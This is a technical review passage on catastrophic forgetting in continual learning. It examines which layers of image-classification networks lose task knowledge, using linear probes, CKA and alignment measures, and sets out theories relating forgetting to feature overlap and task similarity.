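The comparison probably understates the loss, because the scores before task 2 come from each network's own head, and a linear model with access to every activation might have scored higher. Ramasesh and colleagues trained such a model but report only its weights. Before task 2, it relied mostly on the last layers, and afterwards it shifted towards earlier ones. This is consistent with the layer-reset results, although the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the activations it multiplies.

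### Probes at each depth

A single classifier for the whole network can't show how much each stage has lost. Davari and colleagues trained a separate probe at each stage, using the same two-task problem and architectures, and compared the results with the CKA scores that Ramasesh and colleagues had reported. Probe accuracies are in percent, and stage 1 is nearest the input.

| Network and stage | Probe before task 2 | Probe after task 2 | Change | CKA |
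|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 1 | 63.54 | 64.62 | +1.08 | 0.97 |
| ResNet 2 | 68.24 | 69.50 | +1.26 | 0.93 |
| ResNet 3 | 71.62 | 71.34 | −0.28 | 0.88 |
| ResNet 4 | 77.64 | 76.52 | −1.12 | 0.78 |
| ResNet 5 | 80.06 | 78.98 | −1.08 | 0.31 |
| ResNet 6 | 85.82 | 80.10 | −5.72 | 0.22 |
| VGG 1 | 67.94 | 66.86 | −1.08 | 0.95 |
| VGG 2 | 73.60 | 72.52 | −1.08 | 0.93 |
| VGG 3 | 78.58 | 75.68 | −2.90 | 0.85 |
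| VGG 4 | 81.54 | 75.48 | −6.06 | 0.66 |

The ResNet's own accuracy on task 1 fell from about 85 to 63 percent, a loss of some 22 points, while a new classifier trained on its features lost under 6. At the fifth ResNet stage, CKA similarity dropped to 0.31, but probe accuracy fell by only about one point. The two columns come from different training runs, which weakens the comparison a little but can't explain so large a gap.

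Davari and colleagues concluded that the early layers do not forget and that the late ones forget much less than CKA suggests. But the table also suggests that the last stage lost most of what it had contributed to task 1, even though the loss is small next to the total accuracy. Before task 2, the last ResNet stage raised probe accuracy by 5.8 points over the stage before it, and afterwards it added only 1.1 points. In the VGG, the last stage's contribution fell from 3.0 points to slightly below zero.

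The same gap between output and probe accuracy appeared in longer sequences. On ten tasks of split CIFAR-100, an 18-layer ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2 to 20.8 percent, while a new probe reached 64.8 percent. Another experiment used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes other images away. Probe accuracy on the first task then dropped at the first switch to a new task but afterwards stayed level or rose, even though nothing in the training protected old tasks.

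*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) measured probe accuracy on a first task at nine layers as a network learned 49 more tasks. The loss in accuracy rose almost linearly with the size of the layer's largest activation vector, which rose almost linearly with depth. The researchers combine this with an upper bound on a proxy for feature forgetting to infer that eventual forgetting grows linearly from layer to layer. If so, forgetting does not begin at any particular depth. In the two-task results, most of the damage is in the last stage or two, but the 48 extra tasks may well be enough to spread it across more layers.

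### Lost features or a misaligned head

Many kinds of change can cause the gap between the old head and a new probe. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*. They pretrained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then trained it on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with a new head for each. They repeated the sequence five times with the classes assigned to tasks at random. After each task, they trained new probes for all ten tasks.

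Most of the accuracy lost at the output came back with the new probes. Anthes and colleagues call this part misalignment and count only the remainder as forgetting. They then measured how much of the misalignment a rigid movement of the features could explain. For each task they looked for the rotation $R$, scale $s$ and shift $c$ that best map the new features onto the old ones:

$$\min_{s,R,c}\ \sum_x\big\lVert s\,R\,h_{\text{after}}(x)+c-h_{\text{before}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

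This correction, called a Procrustes alignment, keeps all the angles and relative distances between images. It would fully repair the network with the swapped neurons, since a half-turn around the midpoint of the two points returns cats and dogs to their original positions. In the real network, it closed about half the gap between the old head and the new probe. The other half therefore came from changes beyond a rigid movement, such as stretching some directions relative to others, which a linear probe can also undo.

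Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, fitted an unrestricted matrix $M$ and a shift $c$ to bring $Mh_{\text{after}}(x)+c$ as close as possible to $h_{\text{before}}(x)$, then applied a probe from before the later training. If that probe has weights $V$, the result is $VMh_{\text{after}}(x)+Vc$, which is itself a linear classifier on the new features. The best linear probe trained on the new features must do at least as well on its training images, so this test gives a cautious estimate of what survives.

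In an 18-layer ResNet, the linear map restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task. The recovery was incomplete for plain training and for every protection method tested except LwF, and for plain training it shrank slightly as tasks accumulated. A linear map can therefore explain much of the drift, but not all. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* offers a possible reason. When features share directions, new training can disturb the arrangement that kept their interference low, and a new readout can't remove the extra noise.

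Filus and colleagues also studied forgetting at a finer level than whole classes. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features of which only a few are active at once, and treated each feature as a rough stand-in for a visual concept. Many concepts that seemed to vanish after later training reappeared under the linear map. For the others, they trained classifiers to predict from the new activations whether the concept had been present. No concept met their definition of lost, but that definition requires the classifier to miss the concept in every image that contains it. A concept detected in one image out of a hundred still counts as decodable, so this result shows little about how much survived. The average detection scores are more informative, and under plain training they fell as tasks accumulated.

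### Ten tasks and four stages

Trivedi and Melwani probed all four stages of the ResNet-18 whose accuracy on the first task had fallen to zero after ten tasks of split CIFAR-100.

| Stage | Probe after task 1 | Probe after task 10 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 103% |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 104% |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.468 | 76% |

A new head on the frozen backbone scored 0.415. The researchers conclude that catastrophic forgetting is mainly a failure to access knowledge the network still has, and that this failure is concentrated in the last stage and the head. The pattern matches the probe results on two tasks, but the numbers behind it are not very reliable.

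Trivedi and Melwani calculate their 75.7 percent recovery from a starting accuracy of 0.548. With the 0.630 from their other table, it would be 66 percent. Their new head and stage 4 probe are both linear classifiers trained on the backbone's final features, yet the head scored 0.415 and the probe 0.468. A difference in how they trained the two classifiers is a more likely cause than the one they suggest, interference from combining features from all the layers, because a ResNet's head reads only the last stage's output. This five-point gap is over twice the size of the improvements in stages 1 and 2.

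The starting values are also odd. Right after task 1, the probe on the first stage was more accurate than the probe on the last, and both were more accurate than the network's own head, which scored 0.548. In Davari and colleagues' ResNet, by contrast, probe accuracy rose by 22 points from the first stage to the last. A network may have been overfitting if its later stages make its features less useful for the task it has just learned, and its layers may not be typical. The storage argument adds nothing because it relies on reloading saved checkpoints.

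In a follow-up, *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) took their measurements after every task. Averaged over all ten tasks, the first stage kept 100.02 percent of its probe accuracy and the last stage kept 87.82 percent. First-task accuracy fell from 0.770 to 0.094, which doesn't match the earlier paper, so these results evidently come from a different training run or a different kind of test.

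They also measured how many directions each stage's activations use, with a participation ratio that equals 1 when all the variation lies in one direction. The ratio rose from 5.0 to 6.4 in the first stage and from 6.1 to 8.5 in the second, but fell from 9.9 to 8.2 in the third and from 11.4 to 9.1 in the fourth. Zhu and Jin had measured activation rank only in the layer before the head, but in this network the narrowing begins in the third stage.

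The follow-up mainly claims that the geometry of the features predicts how much accuracy a new head can recover. After each task, Trivedi and Melwani measured the average angle between the main directions of the current final features and those from the end of task 1. The angle grew from 0 to 65 degrees, and its correlation with the new head's accuracy was −0.862. A linear formula with three inputs (the angle, the accuracy of a linear probe, and the share of activation variance still in the old directions) explained 82 percent of the variation in the new head's accuracy.

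There are only ten checkpoints to fit, and the rotation angle increases with every task, so any quantity that declines as tasks accumulate will correlate with it. Another input, probe accuracy, is nearly the same measurement as the quantity the formula predicts. The angle's coefficient is +0.001 per degree, so with the other two inputs held fixed, more rotation predicts slightly better recovery. This doesn't support the paper's claim that rotation is the main obstacle.

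They also report that a new classifier for the first task needs only about eight directions out of 512, and that this number doesn't grow over the sequence. They had expected it to grow and present its stability as a discovery. But the classifier has ten classes, so its weight matrix can't have a rank above 10. One of those directions adds the same amount to every class score and changes no prediction, which leaves nine that matter. The measured values were all 7, 8 or 9, so the number could hardly have grown, whatever happened to the features.

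### What counts as a loss

These retention figures don't account for how well a probe would have done before the network trained on the task. Hess and colleagues argue that this omission makes features look far more robust than they are, so their relative forgetting measure divides the probe accuracy lost during later training by the accuracy gained from training on the task.

Suppose a probe reaches an accuracy of 0.60 on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks have taught the backbone useful features. The probe's accuracy is 0.70 right after training and 0.61 after several more tasks. The network's own accuracy goes from 0.20, which is chance level for five classes, to 0.70 and then to 0.25.

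| | Before the task | After the task | After later tasks | Points lost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 9 | 0.09 / 0.10 = 90% |
| Output | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 45 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 90% |

The output has lost five times as many points as the probe, but both have lost nine tenths of what they gained from the task. Trivedi and Melwani's method would put the probe's retention at 0.61/0.70, or 87 percent. This is close to the average they report for their last stage, so their figure is compatible with an almost complete loss of what each task added.

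Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 five-class tasks from MiniImageNet, a 100-class selection of ImageNet photographs, and set aside a twentieth task. They repeated this with five different splits of the classes. Both the probe and the output lost nearly everything they had gained on the sixth task, and the same happened on the other tasks except the first few. On those early tasks, especially the first, the output still lost almost all its gain, but the probe's loss levelled off after one or two more tasks.

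The first task might be special because the network remembers it better. It might also be special because it is the first to teach features that all photographs share, and every later task teaches them again. To decide between these explanations, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. This network can't remember the missing task, but it can learn whatever the other tasks have in common with it. They compared probe accuracy on the missing task in the two networks:

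$$\mathrm{EXC}_{i,j}=\mathrm{LP}_{i,j}-\mathrm{LP}^{\text{without }j}_{i,j},$$

where $\mathrm{LP}_{i,j}$ is the accuracy of a probe for task $j$ after the network has trained on task $i$.

Right after training on each of the first nine tasks, the network that had trained on the task led the one that had not by 12 to 23 points in probe accuracy, and by 15 on average. At the end of the sequence, the average lead was 1 point and the largest was 2.3, with standard errors of a similar size. The final lead on the first task, whose features had seemed the most durable, was 0.1 points, so a probe for its five classes worked just as well on a network that had never trained on them.

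All nine final differences are above zero, so a small amount of task-specific knowledge may remain, as Hess and colleagues acknowledge. But almost everything a probe recovers at the end of the sequence is knowledge the network could have learned elsewhere.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found the same decline in an 18-layer ResNet on split CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. Probe accuracy on the fifth task rose during training, then quickly dropped to about its earlier level. The researchers also tested only the training images that a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them. Probe accuracy rose and fell the same way even on these images, and probes on features learned from other tasks classified a substantial share of them correctly.

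The lost features would also have been useful for other tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the backbone after each task, combined the features from all the copies, and trained a probe on a held-out task. This ensemble learns exactly as the ordinary network does but can't forget. Its probe beat a probe on an untrained network by 36.5 points, compared with 24.9 for the ordinary network. The ensemble has many more features, but it kept its advantage after the researchers compressed them.

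### What a high score in an early layer means

The control changes how to read the first rows of the depth tables. If an early layer detects features that appear in nearly every photograph, training on whales and maples will preserve those features just as well as training on dolphins and apples. The layer's probe score for task 1 can therefore stay at 100 percent, or rise to 104, without the layer keeping anything it learned only from task 1.

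Trivedi and Melwani didn't probe an untrained network, so we don't know how much training on task 1 improved the first stage's probe score. Ramasesh and colleagues got 42 to 54 percent from untrained networks, which shows that the starting level can be high. If Trivedi and Melwani's untrained first stage had scored 0.63, training on task 1 would have added only 0.015, and the layer with "103 percent retention" would have had almost nothing to forget.

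Hess and colleagues ran their control only on the backbone's final features. Running it at every stage would show whether the early layers retain what they learned from a task or simply have features that suit it. The choice of task also matters, because the first task's probe scores benefit most from later training. The depth probes on split CIFAR-10, the main results of Trivedi and Melwani's first study and the nine-layer measurements all track that task.

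### Comparison with joint training

One study does report forgetting in early layers. Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020), in *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, trained networks with a single head on five two-class tasks. They then froze the network up to a chosen layer, gave all the later layers new random weights, and trained those layers on the data from all five tasks together. This resembles the reset-and-retrain experiment on split CIFAR-10, but here the later layers start from random weights and must distinguish all ten classes. They compared the results with those of a network trained on all the data together from the beginning.

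Murata and colleagues took measurements at six points along a small ResNet, the sixth being the final output. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks fell noticeably short from the second point onwards, and the shortfall grew with depth. On photographs of house numbers, it began at the fourth point. A smaller network trained on handwritten digits fell short only at the output. They infer that forgetting reaches earlier layers when tasks are harder.

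Some of the shortfall may not be forgetting. Early layers that never saw cats and trucks together may never have learned what separates them. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this with handwritten digits in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*. Their networks learned to separate odd from even digits on clean images, then small from large digits on noisy ones. The networks were then tested on separating odd from even digits on noisy images. An ensemble of saved copies, which forgets nothing, beat the ordinary sequential network, but networks that had trained on both tasks together beat the ensemble.

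The researchers found the same gap on standard image benchmarks when they split the training data randomly into four parts, with no systematic differences between them. Some features emerge only when a network trains on all the data together, so measuring forgetting as the shortfall against joint training counts features the network never learned as forgotten.

Another of Murata and colleagues' measurements avoids this problem. They rotated the order of the tasks so that each pair of classes appeared in every position, and scored the retrained networks separately on each task. With plain training, scores were higher on the later tasks, even when only the layers up to the third point had stayed frozen. The lack of joint training can't easily explain higher scores on recent tasks, so this is better evidence that fairly early layers forget. The differences at that depth appear to be only a few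 hundredths, much smaller than those near the output.

### What is settled and what is not

The two sides of this debate disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (Zhang, Dou and Wu, 2022) cites evidence that features escape catastrophic forgetting even in plain sequential training, but shows on synthetic data that feature forgetting is widespread. Hess and colleagues don't dispute that new heads recover a great deal of accuracy. A network's features deteriorate less for the old task than its own output suggests, and probes lose more accuracy in late layers than in early ones.

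Whether anything specific to an old task survives in the late layers is less certain. Anthes and colleagues compared each probe with one from just before the network trained on that task. Their probes stayed above this baseline for several tasks afterwards, which they took as a sign that the network had preserved what it learned. Hess and colleagues, who compared against a network that skipped the task, found almost nothing left. Their comparison is stricter because later tasks can improve a network's general features, and the network that skipped the task benefits from this too. Under the other comparison, that improvement could keep a probe above its earlier level even if the network had forgotten the task completely. Both results could still be right, since Anthes and colleagues used a smaller network that had trained on CIFAR-10 first.

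There is less evidence on class-incremental learning. Davari and colleagues and Hess and colleagues only tested probes that choose among the classes of one task. Separating old classes from all the later ones takes distinctions that no single task required, and Murata and colleagues' results suggest that even fairly early layers may lack some of them.

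## Theory: feature overlap and task similarity

The experiments so far show which layers change and how much accuracy the network loses, but they don't let us predict how much accuracy on a particular old task will drop when the network learns a particular new one. To predict this, Ramasesh and colleagues built a small mathematical model, the frozen-feature model, which reduces the network to a fixed set of features and one layer that keeps learning.

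### The frozen-feature model

Write the network's score for an image $x$ as

$$f(x)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}\theta_\mu\, g_\mu(\hat w;x),$$

where the $g_\mu$ are the $p$ features that the backbone computes and the $\theta_\mu$ are the weights of the final layer. The whole network trains normally on task 1. Its backbone weights then stay fixed at their task 1 values, $\hat w$, and only the $\theta_\mu$ learn task 2.

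Raising $\theta_\mu$ slightly raises the score of a new image $x'$ in proportion to that image's feature $g_\mu(x')$. The gradient for $\theta_\mu$ is therefore the sum, over all new images, of $g_\mu(x')$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to that image's score. One training step changes $\theta_\mu$ by minus the learning rate $\eta$ times this gradient. To find the effect on an old image $x$, multiply each weight's change by the old image's own feature and add up:

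$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=g(x)\cdot g(x').$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of an image's $p$ features, and the feature overlap of two images, $\Theta(x,x')$, is the dot product of their lists. The formula is exact for this model because the score is linear in the weights that change.

Suppose an old image and a single new image have an overlap of 0.6, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss derivative is −0.5, so raising the new image's score would lower the loss. The old image's score changes by −0.1 × 0.6 × (−0.5), a rise of 0.03, whether or not a higher score is right for it. If the overlap is zero, the old image's score doesn't change at any step, because the features are fixed and the overlap stays zero.

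The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the formula into a bound,

$$|\Delta f(x)|\le\eta\,\big\lVert\vec\Theta(x)\big\rVert\,\Big\lVert\frac{\partial \vec L}{\partial f}\Big\rVert,$$

where $\vec\Theta(x)$ lists the old image's overlaps with all the new images and the last factor lists the loss derivatives. Now add a second new image, also with an overlap of 0.6 but with a derivative of +0.5. The two contributions cancel and the old score stays where it was, while the bound still allows a change of 0.06. The bound can rule forgetting out, but it can't show that forgetting will happen.

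Overlap is therefore necessary for forgetting in this model but not sufficient. In the 2020 preprint, Ramasesh and colleagues give a counterexample in which task 2 uses exactly the same data as task 1. Overlap is then maximal, but the model does not forget task 1 because task 2 only trains the final layer for longer on the same images.

The change in an old image's score depends on the new image's target score as well as on feature overlap. Suppose there is one old image and one new one, and their feature vectors have length 1 and overlap $c$. After task 1, the final weights equal the old image's features, so its score is 1, which is correct. Training on the new image until its score reaches a target $t$ adds $(t-c)$ times the new image's features to the weights, which changes the old score by $c(t-c)$.

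| Overlap $c$ | Change in old score if the new target is 1 | Change in old score if the new target is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −1.71 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

If both images have the same target, forgetting is greatest when their features partly overlap, and there is none when they overlap completely or not at all. If the targets are opposite, forgetting always increases with overlap. The preprint's claim that very similar tasks cause little forgetting therefore requires similar targets as well as similar features. The summary of this result in the 2021 version omits the condition on targets.

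### A separate head for each task

If each task had its own head directly on top of frozen features, training on task 2 would change nothing that task 1 uses. To get any forgetting, Ramasesh and colleagues put a shared linear layer between the features and the heads. The new head trains first and is then frozen, and the shared layer goes on learning. For heads with a single output, the change in an old image's score becomes

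$$\Delta f^{(1)}(x)=-\eta\,\big(h^{(2)}\cdot h^{(1)}\big)\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f^{(2)}(x')},$$

where $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the weights of the two heads. If their dot product is 0.5, the rise of 0.03 in the earlier example shrinks to 0.015. If the heads are perpendicular, the old score doesn't change even when the features overlap completely. Two random heads with many weights are usually close to perpendicular, so the model gives a reason to expect milder forgetting with separate heads, at least until training brings the heads into line.

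### Alike and unlike tasks

In their first experiments on task similarity, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, such as ships and trucks, and then two others. The networks forgot less of the first task when the second pair was also vehicles (planes and cars) than when it was animals (cats and horses). Networks trained on animals first likewise forgot less when the second pair was also animals. Both results held for VGG, ResNet and DenseNet architectures.

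Starting with four classes reversed the pattern. A network trained first on deer, dogs, ships and trucks and then on planes and cars lost more accuracy on ships and trucks than on deer and dogs. When the second task was cats and horses, it lost more on deer and dogs. The only exception was the truck class in the VGG, which lost more accuracy when the second task was animals.

The distribution-shift version of CIFAR-100 behaved like the four-class case. In one run, the network learned six superclasses, and the second task changed only the kinds of small and medium mammals, for instance replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. Among the four unchanged superclasses, performance fell most on large carnivores, more than on electrical devices, food containers or vehicles.

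The researchers repeated both designs on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. The first task used ten animal classes, ten artifact (man-made object) classes or a mixture of 20 classes, and the second used ten new animal classes or ten new artifact classes. The table gives the drop in accuracy on task 1 as a fraction.

| Task 1 | Task 2 | Drop on animals | Drop on artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Animals | 0.0885 | – |
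| Animals | Artifacts | 0.1832 | – |
| Artifacts | Artifacts | – | 0.2884 |
| Artifacts | Animals | – | 0.3720 |
| Both | Animals | 0.1752 | 0.1532 |
| Both | Artifacts | 0.2057 | 0.2330 |

In the first four rows, switching to the other kind of class clearly led to a larger loss, by 8 to 9 points, than staying with the same kind. The reversal after mixed training is much weaker. Within each of the last two rows, the classes that resembled the new task lost only 2 to 3 points more than the others, about the size of the reported margins of error.

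The first four rows of the table compare the same old classes after different second tasks, but the last two rows do not. With the old classes held fixed in those rows too, animals lost less after new animals (0.1752) than after artifacts (0.2057), which is the original pattern, not the reverse. This is partly because artifacts were the more damaging second task overall. Averaging the four figures cancels that effect and gives a loss of 0.204 for classes similar to the second task and 0.179 for dissimilar ones. The reversal remains, but the ImageNet evidence for it is weak compared with the CIFAR-10 curves.

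The proposed explanation is that the similarity of two tasks depends on what the network has learned to distinguish as well as on the images. A network trained only to separate ships from trucks has not needed to represent animals and objects differently. It therefore represents all second tasks in much the same way, and the one slightly less similar to the first task causes more forgetting. A network trained on two animals and two objects together has had to separate the two kinds, so a second task of one kind overlaps little with the old classes of the other kind and causes little forgetting of them. On this account, both results fit a single curve, with forgetting highest at intermediate similarity and low at either extreme.

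### Trace overlap

A curve with a peak can accommodate an effect in either direction, so the explanation needs a measure of similarity that doesn't rely on the forgetting itself. Ramasesh and colleagues defined trace overlap. Let $\Theta_{12}$ be the table of feature overlaps between every task 1 image and every task 2 image, and let $\Theta_{11}$ and $\Theta_{22}$ be the tables within each task. Then

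$$\text{trace overlap}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{12}\Theta_{12}^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{11}\Theta_{11}^{\top})\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_{22}\Theta_{22}^{\top})}} .$$

Each trace is the sum of the squared entries in a table. CKA compares two sets of features on the same images, while trace overlap compares the same features on two sets of images.

Suppose a task 1 image has features (1, 0, 2) and a task 2 image has (0, 1, 2). Their overlap is 4 and each image's overlap with itself is 5, so the trace overlap is 16/25, or 0.64. Without the third feature, which both images share, it would be zero. The formula doesn't subtract averages, so features common to all images raise the trace overlap. This is probably one reason the plotted values stay above roughly 0.6. In the frozen-feature model, these shared features are harmful because training on new images can change the model's outputs for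 old images through them.

The measurements fit the explanation. After two-class training, the network represented both animals and objects in much the same way as the first task, and the second task whose representations overlapped slightly less with the first task's caused more forgetting. After four-class training, the representations of animals and objects overlapped less, and the dissimilar task caused less forgetting.

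Three further experiments deliberately changed the similarity between tasks. In the first, the network learned planes, cars and a third category, "other", which contained random images from the classes that neither task used. It then learned deer and dogs. The extra category lowered the trace overlap between the tasks and reduced forgetting in all three architectures. But "other" also contained cats, horses and frogs, so the network had trained on more varied images, including animals, before task 2 began, and that alone might have reduced forgetting.

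The second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the data unchanged. It uses the feature rotation from the weight-orthogonalization experiment, with cars and planes as the first task and cats and horses as the second, but varies the angle from 0 to 90 degrees. Large rotations, which lower the overlap between the two tasks' features, almost eliminated forgetting. This confirms that overlap causes forgetting in the frozen-feature model, though this already follows from the formula.

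In the third, they blended each task 2 image and its label with a task 1 image and its label, and varied the proportions. Trace overlap changed steadily with the proportions, but forgetting peaked when the blend was about 10 to 20 percent task 1, close to the dissimilar end of the scale. These percentages follow the plot's caption, but the paper's formula for the blend reverses them.

This is the most direct evidence for the peak, but forgetting would fall as the blend includes more of task 1 even if similarity had no effect, because the added old images keep their old labels and so amount to a form of replay. The rise in forgetting from pure task 2 to a blend with a little of task 1 is harder to explain without overlap.

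### What the model assumes

The frozen-feature model assumes that early layers stay stable, so it shows what follows if they do but is not independent evidence that they do. In the 2020 preprint, Ramasesh and colleagues state that their finding about late layers inspired them to freeze the features.

The model also freezes far more than the experiments support. Everything below the final layer stays fixed, including the late backbone stages, whose activations changed most during task 2. In the model, a new linear probe would recover the old accuracy completely, but Davari and colleagues' probes did not recover all of it at the last ResNet stage. The shared linear layer in the multi-head version represents the late stages, but a single linear layer can't lose a feature that later layers need. The model is best read as describing how one late layer forgets while the layers below it stay fixed.

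Freezing the early layers during task 2 reduces accuracy on the new task only slightly, so the assumption is a workable approximation, but this doesn't mean it holds in ordinary training.

### Features and rules

In other theories, too, similarity has at least two parts. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) studies a small student network that learns from the outputs of one teacher network and then another. The two teachers can be similar in their features, in their readouts (the weights that combine the features), or in both. When one kind of similarity was held constant, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. Worst-case forgetting was lowest when the teachers had perpendicular features and identical readouts.

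Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, put the two parts into a short formula. In the simplified version of their theory, the hidden layers keep their random starting weights and a single shared head learns. The error on task 1 after task 2 is

$$F_{2,1}=2\,(\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}-\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}).$$

Here $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}$ measures how much the features that matter for each task lie in directions both tasks use, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}$ measures how similarly the tasks use those features. A network that outputs zero for every image has an error of 1. When $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}} = 0.8$ and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}} = 0.7$, the error is 0.2. If the tasks share features to the same degree but use them differently, so that $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}} = 0.1$, the error is 1.4. If they share almost no features,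 with $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}} = 0.1$ and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}} = 0.05$, the error is 0.1.

This suggests why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. As one task gradually turns into another, the features may come to overlap before the rules agree, and the gap between feature overlap and rule agreement would then be widest partway. Shan and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which let them vary the shared images and the flipped labels separately. Forgetting followed this gap and didn't depend on the overall feature overlap. Trace overlap doesn't account for labels, so this result is a problem for using it as a general predictor. It presumably works in the animal and object experiments because the labels there vary along with the images.

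Even in linear models, forgetting doesn't always peak at intermediate task similarity. In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023), forgetting between two tasks grows steadily as the tasks become less alike, but in one sequence of four tasks, making some of them less alike reduces forgetting. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that similarity has a non-monotonic effect only when the model has far more weights than it needs.

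### When every layer learns

Newer theory drops the frozen features. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, derive the rate at which the loss on task 1 rises during task 2 when all layers train. For squared error and very small steps it is

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-\sum_{x,\,x'}\Delta(x)\,K(x,x')\,\Delta(x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell}\Phi^{\ell-1}(x,x')\,G^{\ell}(x,x').$$

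The sum runs over old images $x$ and new images $x'$, and $\Delta$ is the correct output minus the actual one. Each layer $\ell$ contributes one term to $K$. The factor $\Phi^{\ell-1}$ is the overlap between the two images' activations entering the layer, and $G^{\ell}$ is the overlap between their backward signals, which measure how the network's output responds to changes in the layer's output. For the final layer, the backward signal is the same for every image, so its term reduces to the feature overlap $\Theta$. The frozen-feature model keeps only this term.

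Suppose a network has three layers with activation overlaps of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 from input to output, and backward overlaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the two overlaps at each layer gives terms of 0.18, 0.30 and 0.50. The frozen-feature model includes only the last term, which leaves out almost half of the total.

In real networks, early activations overlap heavily across tasks, as the subspace measurements on split CIFAR-10 showed, so the first factor in the formula is large for early layers. Their terms can be small only if the backward signals for old and new images are very different, or if positive and negative contributions cancel. Computing each layer's term during task 2 on split CIFAR-10 would directly test whether the early terms are small. It would also measure how much each layer contributes to forgetting at each instant, without resetting any layers.

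The formula gives the rate at one moment, but $K$ changes as the network learns features. Graldi and colleagues control how much the features change with a setting $\gamma_0$. Near zero, training is "lazy", meaning the activations hardly move and the network behaves much like the frozen-feature model. At 1, training is "rich" and the features change substantially. In a ResNet on split CIFAR-10, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply, at about the point where the activations began to change. Final accuracy was highest at an intermediate $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1, because a network that learns too few features also does poorly on new tasks. The threshold was higher when the tasks were more similar.

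Depth is where the theories part ways. Shan and colleagues predict that adding layers reduces interference between tasks that share a head, and so reduces forgetting. Peng and colleagues predict that depth makes the new task's updates line up more closely with the directions that hurt the old task most. Their lower bound on this alignment, for a linear network with $L$ layers, grows as the following matrix becomes more concentrated in a few directions:

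$$\Sigma^{\,2(1-1/L)},$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values of the relation between inputs and outputs in task 1. With one layer the exponent is 0, all the entries become 1, and the old task leaves no trace. With two layers it is 1, and with many it approaches 2. If the singular values are 4, 1, 1 and 1, the largest holds 25 percent of the total with one layer, 57 percent with two and 80 percent with ten. The biggest jump therefore comes from adding a second layer, and the researchers saw the same jump in experiments on handwritten digits.

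The two theories probably disagree because they describe different kinds of training. The theory of Shan and colleagues is exact for infinitely wide networks, whose hidden weights barely change, and the version they discuss also penalizes weight changes between tasks as strongly as possible. Peng and colleagues study networks in which training on task 1 has reshaped every layer and nothing protects the old task. Graldi and colleagues offer a way to connect the two. In the standard ways of scaling a network, depth increases feature learning, which increases forgetting. When they rescaled the network so that feature learning didn't depend on depth, depth didn't affect forgetting. They describe this result as preliminary, and their exact theory covers only one hidden layer.

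Peng and colleagues' proof covers only the first step of training on task 2, and it assumes that the new task is a random rotation of the old one. They also measure alignment relative to a random change in the weights. Because a random change does less harm in a bigger network, higher alignment doesn't translate directly into more forgetting. More importantly for this report, the theory doesn't favour early or late layers. The subspace that confines a layer's updates depends on the layers before and after it, and the expression treats the first and last layers as mirror images. A theory in which all layers learn can thus predict severe forgetting without predicting that late layers cause it.

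The most general result is from Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*. It covers networks of any depth in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, as in a fully connected ReLU network without bias terms. All layers train, with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. They prove that as this penalty approaches zero, learning a task amounts to moving to the nearest set of weights that classifies the task correctly with a margin.

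For linear models, alternating between two compatible tasks in this way eventually solves both. Schliserman and colleagues show that this can fail for a model with four weights, whose output is $(u_1^2-v_1^2)x_1+(u_2^2-v_2^2)x_2$. Leaving out some tiny adjustments, task 1 has the single input (1/9, 1), task 2 has (1/9, −1), and both require an output of at least 1. Setting $u_1$ to about 3 and the other weights to zero solves both tasks. Starting from zero, though, the nearest solution to task 1 is to raise $u_2$ to about 1, and the nearest solution to task 2 is then to change $u_2$ and $v_2$. Learning one task at a time never leads the model to use $x_1$, so it always gets one of the tasks wrong, however often they alternate.

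This resembles the finding by Hess, Jha and colleagues that some features emerge only when a network sees all the data together. The loss here comes from the shape of the solution sets, not from any particular layer. The model behaves like a two-layer network whose layers share the same weights, so it has no separate early and late parts to compare.

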